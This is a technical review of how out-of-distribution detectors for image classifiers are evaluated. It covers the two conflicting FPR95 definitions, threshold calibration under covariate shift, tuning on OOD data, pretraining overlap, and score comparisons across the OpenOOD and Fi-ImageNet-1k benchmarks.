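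*OpenOOD v1.5* already provides the data for a better test. It holds out 5,000 ImageNet images for tuning the detectors and keeps 45,000 for testing. An evaluator could set the threshold λ on the 5,000 and report the recall on the 45,000. Chance alone would shift the recall by about 0.3 points, so a gap of several points from 95 percent would show that something else was wrong.

### When familiar classes look different

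A larger calibration set doesn't help if the new data comes from a different distribution. Under covariate shift, such as a new camera or bad weather, the scores of familiar classes often fall. Suppose the ID scores follow a normal distribution, and after calibration their average drops by d standard deviations. With λ frozen, recall becomes

$$\text{ID recall} = \Phi(1.645 - d)$$

If the average score drops by half a standard deviation, recall falls from 95 to 87 percent, so the detector rejects two and a half times as many in-distribution inputs as before. A drop of one standard deviation reduces recall to 74 percent. If the average stays the same but the standard deviation grows by 50 percent, recall falls to 86 percent.

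The same formula gave the false positive rate for OOD inputs in the earlier normal example. The detector uses only the score, so it treats a blurred dog and an unfamiliar animal alike if their scores are equal.

In 2023, *OpenOOD v1.5* tested how well detectors distinguish in-distribution (ID) images from out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. Its "full-spectrum" benchmark adds three datasets to the ordinary ImageNet test images and counts them all as ID. ImageNet-C contains corrupted photographs, ImageNet-R contains drawings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected in much the same way as the originals. With these datasets added, the AUROC of most detectors on near-OOD data fell by more than 10 percent. For maximum softmax probability on a ResNet-50, it fell from 76.0 to 60.8.

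The AUROC of 60.8 covers all 95,000 ID images in the test, of which 50,000 are shifted. It is a weighted average of the AUROCs for the ordinary and the shifted images, so the shifted images alone must have an AUROC of about 47. A shifted image of a known class therefore scored lower than a near-OOD image slightly more than half the time, and no threshold could have separated the two groups well.

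Changing how the classifier was trained reduced the drop in performance. The detector with the smallest drop, from 72.9 to 66.2, used a classifier trained on groups of related classes. Training on images artificially altered by a method called AugMix raised the full-spectrum AUROC of another score from 61.2 to 69.7. Post-hoc detection leaves the classifier's training unchanged, but users may be able to choose a classifier that was already trained in these ways.

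Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, measured how many familiar images maximum softmax probability rejects at a fixed threshold, which AUROC doesn't show. They set the threshold at 95 percent recall on ImageNet's validation images and applied it to shifted images of the same classes. The table also gives the classifier's accuracy on each set before any rejection.

| Images | ResNet-50: accepted | ResNet-50: accuracy | ViT-B-16: accepted | ViT-B-16: accuracy |
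|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 94% | 72% | 94% | 77% |
| Sketches | 66% | 24% | 60% | 29% |
| ImageNet-R | 72% | 36% | 54% | 44% |
| ImageNet-A | 82% | 0% | 60% | 21% |

Recall barely changed on the new photographs but fell by about 30 points on sketches. A more accurate classifier did not preserve recall. The vision transformer ViT-B-16 labelled more of the ImageNet-R images correctly than the ResNet-50 did, but the detector accepted far fewer of them with ViT-B-16.

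The classifier would have misclassified some of the rejected images, so a fall in recall is not always a loss. But detectors also reject many correctly classified images. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tested seven detectors at a threshold that rejects 75 percent of its OOD images. All seven discarded significantly more correctly classified images from the shifted datasets than from ImageNet. Because that threshold is set on OOD data, the result shows that detectors confuse the two kinds of shift, but not what recall a user would get with the usual threshold at 95 percent in-distribution recall.

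Recent detectors for language models are also sensitive to changes in familiar data. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) fits a detector to a language model's internal activations on safe text and flags unusual activations as unsafe. The false alarm rate was between 12 and 92 percent across six language models on harmless text from two sources absent from the training data, a set of commonsense questions and a set of ordinary requests for help. Adjusting the scores with 1 percent of the unsafe data and 1 percent of the new harmless data reduced the rate to 4.1 percent or less, but the detector was supposed to work without examples of unsafe data.

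### A class can lose most of its inputs

Recall of 95 percent is an average over all in-distribution inputs. In a test with 100 equally common classes, a detector could reject every image of five classes and none of the others and still have 95 percent recall. Failures on rare classes are especially easy to overlook, since rejecting all of a class that makes up 1 percent of the data lowers recall by only one percentage point.

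Chen and colleagues found that false alarms were similarly concentrated within safe text. They grouped the activations of the language model LLaMA3-8B into clusters and applied one threshold with an overall false alarm rate of 5 percent. In 71 of the 98 clusters with at least ten safe inputs, the detector flagged none of the safe inputs, while in seven others it flagged more than half.

The obvious remedy is a separate threshold for each class. Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, tried this on microscope images of mouse liver. Their network labels each pixel as healthy tissue or one of several known anomalies, such as inflammation or dead tissue, and a detector based on Mahalanobis distance flags anything else as OOD. To test OOD detection, they held back apoptosis (a kind of cell death) and artifacts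 from staining and processing.

The score distributions of the known anomalies differed from that of healthy tissue and from one another. With a single threshold, the detector wrongly rejected only 0.07 percent of healthy tissue but 28.1 percent of the known anomalies. For the second version, Graf and colleagues grouped the calibration pixels by predicted class and set a threshold for each group:

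| | Single threshold | Class-specific thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Known anomalies rejected as OOD | 28.1% | 3.6% |
| OOD tissue accepted as a known anomaly | 0.7% | 10.5% |
| OOD tissue accepted as healthy | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The class-specific thresholds rejected far fewer known anomalies than the single threshold but accepted more OOD tissue. Graf and colleagues prefer them because known anomalies are likely to be more common in practice, and because mistaking one anomaly for another is less dangerous than calling it healthy. Part of the difference arises because they chose each version's recall target separately on validation data. The target was 98.6 percent for the single threshold and 99.6 percent for the class-specific ones, and the higher target alone would reduce rejections. They also set the thresholds on training and validation data together, so recall on new tissue may be lower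 than the targets.

Some healthy liver cells store less glycogen, a form of sugar, than most of those in the training data, and the detector flagged part of this tissue as OOD. A separate threshold for each class cannot correct this, because the uneven rejection occurs within the healthy class.

Class-specific thresholds are also each set from less data. Ten thousand calibration images spread evenly over 100 classes leave 100 for each, so the false alarm rate of each class has a standard deviation of about 2 points. The 5,000 images that *OpenOOD v1.5* holds out for ImageNet leave five per class, but a conformal threshold needs at least 19 before it can reject anything at the 5 percent level. Grouping similar classes would help, but it would weaken the guarantee for each class.

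The true class of a new input is also unknown, so the detector uses the threshold for the predicted class, as Graf and colleagues do. The recall target therefore applies to the inputs that the classifier assigns to a class. If the classifier often mistakes a rare disease for a common one, those images get the common disease's threshold, and recall for the rare disease can still be well below the target.

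### Accepted inputs can still be misclassified

The 95 percent target does not measure the classifier's accuracy. The ResNet-50 that Averly and Chao tested labels 76.1 percent of ImageNet's validation images correctly. If a detector accepts 95 percent of the validation images, at least 18.9 of every 95 accepted images, or about one in five, have the wrong label. That minimum assumes the classifier mislabeled every rejected image.

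Averly and Chao propose a different goal for the detector, which is to accept inputs that the classifier labels correctly and reject the rest. It should therefore reject misclassified ID images as well as all images of new classes, for which the classifier has no correct label. Whether it should accept an image under covariate shift depends on the classifier. For example, it should accept a sketch only when used with a network that recognizes the sketch.

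*OpenOOD v1.5* counts every blurred dog as ID. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) objects that some shifts make the classification task ill-posed, even though the classes are the same, and that a detector should then reject the input. Averly and Chao's definition avoids treating all covariate shift alike, because the detector should accept the dog if the classifier recognizes it and reject it if not. However, the definition doesn't distinguish recognizing the dog from guessing its label correctly by luck.

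Under the new definition, Averly and Chao set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 percent of correctly classified ID images, which requires a labeled calibration set. Misclassified images usually have lower scores, so leaving them out raises the threshold. For the ResNet-50 with maximum softmax probability, this reduced the share of iNaturalist plant and animal photographs accepted as ID from 52.8 to 29.6 percent.

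The score itself is no better than before. At the higher threshold, the detector accepts only about 87 percent of all ID images, so much of the improvement comes from rejecting more ID images. The higher threshold is useful if the classifier would have mislabeled most of those images anyway. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy*, a 2024 paper, supports the idea that misclassified ID images cause much of the difficulty. In its CIFAR-10 tests, every detector separated OOD images much better from correctly classified ID images than from misclassified ones.

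But Averly and Chao found that the detector still accepted 61.7 percent of the misclassified ImageNet images at the higher threshold. It did worse with the energy score, which also uses the overall level of the logits, accepting 74.9 percent. The detector misses many of the classifier's mistakes because their scores are normal for familiar data. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) says that Averly and Chao's definition reveals the problems of existing methods without providing a solution.

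## Where can OOD data still influence the result?

A published FPR95 can depend on OOD data in several ways. The threshold λ doesn't depend on OOD data when it is set on in-distribution data, but some papers define FPR95 so that the OOD test images determine the threshold. Researchers may also use OOD images to tune a score or choose which score to report, and the pretraining data may have included the supposedly unseen classes.

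### Two metrics called FPR95

Papers that count OOD data as the positive class use the name FPR95 for a different metric, the share of ID data that a detector rejects when it detects 95 percent of the OOD data.

*Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) uses the names FPR95_ID and FPR95_OOD to show which class is treated as positive, and notes that papers refer to one another but switch between the two metrics without saying so. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues describe the same mismatch in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, and add that some papers never state which class is positive.

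Suppose ID scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores follow one with mean −3 and standard deviation 2. With ID data as the positive class, the threshold is −1.645, and 25 percent of OOD inputs score above it. With the same detector and data but OOD as the positive class, the threshold has to rise to 0.29 to catch 95 percent of OOD inputs, and 61 percent of ID inputs score below that.

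For OOD scores with mean −d and standard deviation σ, the two metrics are

$$\text{FPR95}_{\text{ID}} = \Phi\left(\frac{1.645 - d}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{FPR95}_{\text{OOD}} = \Phi(1.645\,\sigma - d)$$

If σ is 1, the formulas are identical. With other widths, the choice of metric can reverse a ranking:

| OOD mean | OOD standard deviation | AUROC | FPR95_ID | FPR95_OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
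| −2 | 1 | 92% | 36% | 36% |
| −3 | 2 | 91% | 25% | 61% |
| −1.5 | 0.5 | 91% | 61% | 25% |

The last two rows have the same AUROC, yet each looks far better than the other under one of the definitions.

Both definitions of FPR95 give low values for very good detectors. If a detector accepts less than 5 percent of OOD inputs at the usual threshold, it rejects more than 95 percent of them. Lowering the threshold until it rejects exactly 95 percent can only reduce the number of rejected ID inputs, so FPR95 under the other definition is at most 5 percent too. Confusing the two therefore does most harm on harder tests, where both rates are well above 5 percent.

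### A new threshold for every test set

When OOD data is the positive class, each OOD dataset gets its own threshold, but a user has to choose one threshold for all inputs.

If the detector with OOD scores around −3 is also tested on a second OOD dataset, with scores around −4 and a standard deviation of 1, the threshold is 0.29 for the first dataset and −2.355 for the second. The detector therefore rejects 61 percent of ID inputs in the first test and 1 percent in the second. A paper might report the average, 31 percent, but a user who wants to catch 95 percent of each kind of OOD input has to use the higher threshold and reject 61 percent of ID inputs.

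When ID data is the positive class, the threshold λ stays at −1.645 for both OOD datasets. The detector accepts 25 percent of the first and 1 percent of the second, an average of 13 percent.

### Which definition is in use?

Either in-distribution (ID) or OOD samples can be treated as the positive class. *OpenOOD* originally described AUROC in terms of "a positive ID example" and a "negative OOD example". *OpenOOD v1.5* reversed this, stating that "we treat the 'anomalous' OOD samples as positive", which it calls the convention in machine learning. Both versions define FPR@95 as the false positive rate at a 95 percent true positive rate, but under the v1.5 convention that true positive rate is recall on OOD samples instead of ID samples.

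OpenOOD's public leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), came out with version 1.5, so its FPR@95 is presumably the share of ID images rejected. It is still worth confirming the positive class in the evaluation code before comparing this figure with one from another paper.

Other software also differs on which class is positive. pytorch-ood labels OOD inputs as positive (*Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*), while the detectors library labels ID inputs as positive. TorchUncertainty makes users name the positive class, which is the safest design. In the literature, *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts ID data as positive, whereas Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) count OOD data as positive in *OOD-RL-Bench*.

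*OOD-RL-Bench* also illustrates what a threshold set on OOD data leaves out. In this benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, an agent lands a simulated spacecraft, a fault sets in after a third of the flight, and the detector scores every time step. Mittag and colleagues define the false positive rate as "the proportion of same-time clean scores that trigger an alarm" when the threshold catches 95 percent of the scores after the fault. They calculate this rate for each of 20 flights, using a separate threshold for each, and then average the results.

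One fault multiplies each change in the spacecraft's state by a constant. The best detector for it predicts the next state and measures the error. Its false positive rate fell from 69.5 percent for a mild version of the fault to 17.0 percent for a severe one. Part of this drop occurs because the severe fault produces higher anomaly scores, so the threshold can be set higher and still catch 95 percent of faulty cases.

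Mittag and colleagues also tested the alarm as it would run in practice, with a threshold taken from fault-free flights. For this detector, they used the highest score on held-out clean data. On the severe fault, the alarm then took 297 steps on average, out of the 334 that remained after the fault began. Flights with no alarm counted as 334. A reader who saw only the benchmark's false positive rate of 17 percent would expect a useful alarm. The threshold was especially cautious, and the alarm would have fired sooner with a lower one, but the benchmark's rate doesn't describe how the alarm performs at either threshold.

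### Settings tuned on OOD data

Even if everyone used the ID-positive definition, OOD data could still affect the score. Most scores have settings that someone has to choose, and ID data is little help in choosing them. In ReAct, for example, the user picks a percentile, and ID activations then determine the cap. The detector accepts 95 percent of ID data at the matching threshold whether the user picks the 90th percentile or the 99th, so the user needs OOD inputs, or a substitute for them, to find out which percentile rejects more OOD inputs.

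The main scores differ in what their authors used:

- Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN's temperature and step size on OOD images.
- Lee and colleagues found the weight of each layer in the original Mahalanobis detector by fitting a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to ID and OOD examples.
- For ReAct, Sun, Guo and Li chose the 90th percentile using images of random noise as a substitute for real OOD data.

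According to *OpenOOD v1.5*, the settings for both ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector were chosen using test samples. Their published results therefore overstate how well the two methods detect other kinds of unfamiliar data.

ASH's pruning level raises the same problem as ReAct's cap, and recent benchmarks set both by search. *One Model, Many Behaviors* tries seven pruning levels for ASH and six percentiles for ReAct on held-out ID and OOD data. It also tries eight combinations for ODIN, from four temperatures and two step sizes, and 42 for GEN. Maximum softmax probability has nothing to tune. A score with more combinations has more chances to fit the tuning data, which helps on similar test data but may not help on other data.

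Researchers who tune a detector on OOD validation data also choose how many hyperparameter values to try. *Image based Outlier Synthesis* (2026) follows OpenOOD in tuning ODIN this way, but in one of its settings it tries seven step sizes, up to 0.0098, while OpenOOD specifies only 0.0014 and 0.0028. Two papers can therefore both report "ODIN, tuned as in OpenOOD" for different detectors.

### How separate are OpenOOD's validation sets?

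*OpenOOD v1.5* provides validation sets so that tuning does not use the test images. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, these contain 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from 20 classes of TinyImageNet. For ImageNet, they contain 5,000 ID images and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, a collection of photographs chosen to show none of the ImageNet classes. The stated rule is that OOD validation and test data must share no classes.

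This is an improvement, but the separation is incomplete. The rest of TinyImageNet is one of the near-OOD test sets for CIFAR, and the rest of OpenImage-O is one of the far-OOD test sets for ImageNet. Images from one collection share a source, a typical resolution and a style of photography, and a setting can suit these shared features even when the classes differ. Results on the other test sets, such as iNaturalist or textures, are better evidence of how well a method detects new OOD data.

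A result from the same benchmark suggests that the concern is justified. Outlier exposure is a method that includes OOD images in the classifier's training. *OpenOOD v1.5* used images from 597 ImageNet classes that are similar to those in TinyImageNet but absent from the OOD test sets. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure reached a near-OOD AUROC of 88.3, compared with 81.1 for the best post-hoc score. Its far-OOD AUROC was only 81.4, compared with 82.9 for the best post-hoc score. The paper concludes that such data helps mainly when the test data resembles it. Retraining a network gives OOD data much more influence than choosing a percentile does, so tuning the percentile probably has a much smaller effect.

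*OpenOOD v1.5* tunes for the best AUROC, which may not give the lowest FPR95. It also uses the validation samples to choose which saved copy of a trained network to test, so OOD data can affect the choice of classifier.

The OpenOOD software (2022) leaves its automatic search for settings off by default. Leaving it off does not remove the influence of OOD data, because such data also influenced the choice of default settings. *One Model, Many Behaviors* warns that defaults usually suit networks trained in the standard way, and repeats the search for each of its 56 networks to make the comparison fair.

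### What does tuning without the right OOD data cost?

Lee and colleagues tuned the Mahalanobis detector and ODIN twice, once on OOD images and once on ID images altered to fool the classifier. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the OOD data, the Mahalanobis detector accepted about 4 percent of OOD images when tuned on OOD images and about 24 percent when tuned on altered ID images. For ODIN, the share rose from about 13 to 60 percent. With TinyImageNet and LSUN as the OOD data, it rose by only a few percentage points for both detectors. The increase therefore depends on the OOD data, and someone who has none cannot tell in advance whether it will be large.

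The later benchmark results point the same way. In the original experiments, ODIN clearly beat maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-10. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, which tunes ODIN on separate validation data, it did worse:

| Score, on CIFAR-10 | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| ODIN | 82.9 | 88.0 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 84.2 | 89.7 |
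| Mahalanobis, several layers | 60.4 | 73.9 |

The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector accepted only 3.6 percent of house numbers in its original test. House numbers are part of the far-OOD group here, and the detector's average for that group was the lowest in the table by a wide margin.

Besides tuning, the networks and most of the OOD datasets changed between the old and new results. *OpenOOD v1.5* leaves out the resized LSUN and TinyImageNet images used in the ODIN experiments because they contain obvious artifacts that make detection trivial. ODIN still scored higher than maximum softmax probability on ImageNet's far-OOD data, at 89.5 against 85.2. Because of these changes, the table doesn't show how much of the decline comes from tuning, but it is a good reason not to expect a new user to get the original error rates.

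### Picking the best score after the test

A score with no settings can still benefit from OOD data if someone chooses it because it performed best on that data. *OpenOOD v1.5* reports AUROC for 20 post-hoc methods in eight tests, one near-OOD and one far-OOD for each of four ID datasets. Six methods come first in at least one test.

ReAct has the best average over the eight tests, 85.5, while the baseline, maximum softmax probability, averages 83.9. Somebody who picked the best method for each test after seeing the results would report an average of 87.4. That is about 2 points above ReAct, a larger gap than ReAct's 1.6-point lead over the baseline.

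Most of that gain comes from matching the score to the classifier. Choosing one score for each ID dataset, and using it for both near-OOD and far-OOD data, still gives an average of 87.1. *One Model, Many Behaviors* supports this with a variance analysis across 56 networks and 21 scores. The choice of score alone explains 7 percent of the variation in AUROC, while the particular pairing of network and score explains 21 percent. The category of OOD data explains 34 percent.

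A user therefore has a good reason to choose a score for their own network. But if they use the test sets to choose it, the reported error rate is measured on the same data that guided the choice.

Picking the best of many scores also adds luck to the result. Suppose 20 scores are equally good and each accepts 40 percent of OOD inputs in the long run. On a test set of 1,000 OOD images, each result has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would accept about 37 percent on average. Errors on the same images tend to be correlated, so the advantage from luck would be smaller in practice, and a larger test set would shrink it further. Neither would reduce the advantage of a score that suits only the test data.

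Choosing the test data after seeing results can change the reported result even more. For the standard ResNet-50, *One Model, Many Behaviors* reports an average FPR95 of 42 percent over all scores and eight OOD datasets, with a standard deviation of 28 points. (The paper uses OpenOOD's framework, so this is probably FPR95_OOD.) With that much variation, an author could support almost any claim by choosing the right combination of scores and datasets. *OpenOOD v1.5* compared the evaluation settings of more than 100 papers and found no consistent pattern in the OOD datasets they used. This inconsistency makes it hard to notice when datasets are chosen to flatter a method, though it doesn't show that anyone has done so.

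Sometimes a paper has to use different scores for different tasks. *Image based Outlier Synthesis* uses ODIN and SCALE for two of its settings, but NNGuide and Relation to tell known aircraft and cars from unknown ones. Distinguishing between similar aircraft may well require a different kind of score. The comparison is fair if the scores were chosen using validation data, but too favourable if they were chosen using the test results.

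### Classes that the network has already seen

"Unseen" normally means that a class is missing from the classifier's labels. But many networks train on a much larger collection of images before learning these labels, and that collection may include the OOD classes.

OOD data can still influence the result through pretraining. SSB-hard, one of the two near-OOD datasets for ImageNet, has 49,000 images from 980 classes of ImageNet-21K, the full collection from which the usual thousand ImageNet classes come. ImageNet-21K is also a common pretraining set, so a network pretrained on it may have learned to recognize the same classes that it later has to reject. The post-hoc detector never uses those labels, but the features it uses may already separate those classes from the ID classes.

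*OpenOOD v1.5* avoids this in its main experiments by using networks trained only on the thousand classes. Vision transformers trained this way were no better at OOD detection than ResNets. The paper also tested CLIP, which GROOD uses too, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. Both are the same size as the ordinary vision transformer but had far more pretraining. A linear classifier on DINOv2's features beat the ordinary transformer in every OOD test. CLIP was much better on far-OOD data, but its near-OOD results were unclear.

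More pretraining evidently helped, since the size and type of network were the same. There are at least two possible explanations. Large and varied training data may produce better features for everything, including things absent from that data. Or the network may detect the OOD test images because its pretraining data included many similar images. Separating the two explanations would require removing the OOD classes from the pretraining data, retraining the network and comparing the results, which is expensive for models of this size.

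GROOD did far better on house numbers and textures, which are common on the web, than on unknown aircraft variants. The aircraft variants are probably rarer in CLIP's training data, but they also look much more like the ID classes, so either difference could explain the gap.

Whether overlap between the pretraining data and the OOD test classes is a flaw depends on how the error rate will be used. A shop whose product classifier receives photographs of pets and furniture will benefit from a network pretrained on pets and furniture. But a low error rate on classes from the pretraining data is weak evidence that a hospital's network will flag a disease nobody has described yet. The two users need different tests, and neither can tell from a single FPR95 on "unseen" classes which test was run.

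### A protocol for an independent FPR95

An evaluator can keep most of these influences out by deciding things in the right order.

1. Fix the classifier and record all its training data, including any used for pretraining. Compare the classes in that data with those in the OOD test sets, and report results separately for test classes that overlap.
2. Divide the held-out ID data into three parts, for tuning, for calibration and for testing. With ImageNet, the 5,000 validation images in *OpenOOD v1.5* could serve for tuning, and its 45,000 test images could provide 5,000 for calibration and 40,000 for testing.
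3. Choose the score and its settings without the OOD test sets. If this requires OOD images, take them from a different collection, with different classes. Tune for FPR95 if that is the figure to be reported, and state how many combinations the search covered.
4. Set λ on the calibration images and freeze it.
5. Apply the same λ to every OOD test set and report each false positive rate by name. Report the recall on the ID test images next to them, since it will not be exactly 95 percent.
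6. State what the rate measures. Averly and Chao write FPR(S-OOD)@TPR(ID)=95, where S-OOD means images of new classes, and this notation leaves no doubt about the positive class. Averages need a definition too: *In or Out?* gives every OOD class equal weight, however many images it has.
7. If several scores took part, publish all their results. If the evaluator now recommends the winner, its error rate should come from another OOD dataset that played no part in choosing it.

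An evaluator with only a few OOD datasets can hold out each one in turn for testing and tune on the rest. The chosen score and settings may differ between rounds, so the results describe the whole procedure, including the search, rather than a single detector.

Rotation cannot undo the influence of earlier research. Textures and iNaturalist have been standard test sets for years, and authors developed many of today's scores and default settings while watching results on them. A dataset collected after a score was published avoids that, provided that its classes are also absent from the pretraining data. Even then, the false positive rate applies to that dataset. (If some of its images show ID objects by mistake, the rate will also count correct acceptances as errors.)

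## Which scores accept the fewest unfamiliar inputs at 95 percent recall?

Mahalanobis distance on features normalized to the same length gives the lowest false positive rates on most recent image classifiers. But the choice of score usually matters less than the choice of out-of-distribution data. On one strong classifier, the lowest rate among 21 scores ranges from 1.2 to 65.0 percent, depending on the test set.

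### A test set made from labelling mistakes

The 65.0 percent comes from images in ImageNet. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) searched ImageNet's validation set for pictures that show none of its thousand classes. All 50,000 images have a class label, but some labels are wrong, and a recent relabelling project had left 2,597 images without a class. Two annotators separately examined each of these, using a description from the language model GPT-5.4, reverse image search results, the original label, and lists of ImageNet classes that people or models might confuse with the picture. When they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and the researchers excluded any image without full agreement.

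The final set has 655 OOD images from 522 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, originally labelled as an electric ray. Others show a concert tuba labelled as a French horn and a hexagonal pattern labelled as a honeycomb. Just over half show close relatives of the class in the original label. Another 962 images turned out to show an ImageNet class, and 980 were too ambiguous to use. The other 48,365 validation images serve as the ID data.

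Rozumnyi and colleagues then ran 21 post-hoc scores on eight classifiers. The table gives FPR95 on the 655 images, with in-distribution data as the positive class. Relative Mahalanobis++ uses the length normalization of Mahalanobis++ and subtracts a background distance, as the relative Mahalanobis score does.

| Classifier | Maximum softmax probability | Energy | Relative Mahalanobis++ | Lowest of 21 scores |
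|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.8% | 88.9% | 80.2% | 80.2% (relative Mahalanobis++) |
| SwinV2-B | 78.0% | 73.4% | 75.6% | 73.3% (NAC) |
| ConvNeXt-B | 78.0% | 70.8% | 69.2% | 69.2% (relative Mahalanobis++) |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.3% | 74.5% | 70.5% | 69.0% (Mahalanobis++) |
| DINOv2-g | 79.1% | 71.1% | 69.5% | 68.7% (ViM) |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 77.3% | 69.9% | 67.8% | 67.8% (relative Mahalanobis++) |
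| EVA02-L | 70.5% | 67.2% | 65.0% | 65.0% (Mahalanobis++) |
| DINOv3-7B | 80.2% | 70.8% | 64.4% | 64.4% (relative Mahalanobis++) |

The best combination of score and classifier still accepts 64.4 percent of the unfamiliar images. A score from the Mahalanobis family, used with normalized features, has the lowest rate on six of the eight classifiers. On the other two, the family comes within 2.3 percentage points of the lowest rate. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 22 other classifiers, and no score accepted less than 64.4 percent on any of them. The Mahalanobis family had the lowest rate on 24 of all 30 classifiers.

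Relative Mahalanobis++ leads by a small margin. Averaged over the eight classifiers, it accepts 70.3 percent of the unfamiliar images, compared with 73.3 percent for the much simpler energy score and 78.4 percent for maximum softmax probability. A random score would accept 95 percent.

These images are harder than most inputs a user would receive, because each had already passed a human check as a picture of an ImageNet class. They show none of the classifier's classes but come from the same collection process as the ID data, so they are out-of-distribution in only one of two senses that usually go together. ImageNet's training images went through that process too, so the classifier may have been trained on some Denison barbs labeled as electric rays. It would then be reasonable for a score that measures similarity to the training data to accept Denison barbs.

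### The same classifier on other test sets

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested EVA02-L, a large vision transformer and the most accurate of the eight classifiers, on 14 other collections of OOD images. The lowest FPR95 of any score was 1.2 percent on plant photographs from iNaturalist, 5.8 percent on OpenImage-O, 33.1 percent on SSB-hard and 48.2 percent on IN1k-OOD. IN1k-OOD contains 50,000 images from a thousand other classes of the full ImageNet.

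Each of these figures comes from the score that did best on that dataset. Seven different scores produced the best results, including ViM for the plants and NAC for IN1k-OOD, but a user has to run one score on everything. Using relative Mahalanobis++ on both IN1k-OOD and the 655 ImageNet images raises the IN1k-OOD rate from 48.2 to 53.0 percent and leaves the ImageNet rate at 65.0 percent. The rates for the plants and the ImageNet images would still be far apart under any sensible choice of score.

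*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) measures a related optimistic bias, using 11 ImageNet classifiers and six architectures trained on CIFAR-100. It compares results under the usual protocol with results after holding out the OOD test dataset. The usual protocol gave better results on every dataset in both benchmarks, so the advantage did not come from one unusual dataset.

### What the names of the unknown classes would add

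Vision-language models such as CLIP can classify an image without ImageNet training by comparing it with the names of the classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight of these models. When the models used only the ImageNet class names, the lowest FPR95 on the 655 images was 71.8 percent, which was worse than that of the best ordinary classifiers.

The NegLabel method adds names of classes outside ImageNet and scores an image by the share of its total similarity that falls on the ImageNet names. An image that matches one of the added names better therefore gets a low score. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for 20 things that people could easily confuse with each ImageNet class. The best model's FPR95 fell to 51.3 percent with these as the added names, and to 6.0 percent with the true names of the 522 OOD classes.

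The model's features therefore contain nearly all the information needed to reject these images, if someone specifies what to look for. The generated names are guesses about the OOD data, and they can be poor guesses. They gave an average FPR95 of 40.4 percent on the iNaturalist plants across the eight models. Names chosen from a general dictionary to be unlike the ImageNet classes gave 1.2 percent on the plants, but 74.6 percent on the 655 ImageNet images.

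### How the ranking looked in OpenOOD v1.5

The Mahalanobis family was not always in front. *OpenOOD v1.5* compared nearly 40 methods and found no score that won everywhere. These are some of its AUROC results, with a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
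| Nearest neighbour | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ReAct | 87.1 | 90.4 | 77.4 | 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 | 92.2 | 77.0 | 86.4 |

ASH and ReAct led on ImageNet, but ASH was the worst of these six on CIFAR-10. Near-OOD data was harder for every score. On ImageNet, the best result beat maximum softmax probability by only 2.2 points on near-OOD data, compared with 10.5 points on far-OOD data. The paper attributes this partly to the literature's focus on far-OOD data.

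Changing the classifier's training could help more than changing the score. Training a ResNet-50 on images altered by AugMix raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 78.2 to 82.2, the highest in the comparison.

ASH and ReAct lost much of their advantage on two vision transformers, whereas relative Mahalanobis distance worked much better on the transformers than on the ResNet-50. The transformers were about five points more accurate than the ResNet-50, but detection was not clearly better on them, perhaps because researchers had designed most post-hoc scores for convolutional networks.

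### What later comparisons changed

Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet classifiers on five of OpenOOD's datasets, also treating ID data as the positive class. Mahalanobis++ had the lowest average FPR95 on 30 of the classifiers, and its relative version did on six more. The next table shows their averages alongside those for the eight classifiers that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested on the 655 ImageNet images.

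| Score | 44 classifiers, five OOD datasets | Eight classifiers, Fi-ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 72.1% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 38.9% | 70.3% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 77.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 78.7% |
| GEN | 43.6% | 74.9% |
| Nearest neighbour | 48.9% | 82.0% |
| ReAct | 51.0% | 75.2% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 52.7% | 78.4% |
| Energy | 53.0% | 73.3% |
| ASH | 90.7% | 92.2% |

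The two normalized Mahalanobis scores rank first and second in both columns, but in opposite order. On the 655 ImageNet images, the relative version did best on 18 of 30 classifiers and plain Mahalanobis++ on four. This fits the reasoning of Ren and colleagues, who subtracted the background distance specifically to detect near-OOD images. Energy does much better in the second column than in the first, where it is no better than maximum softmax probability.

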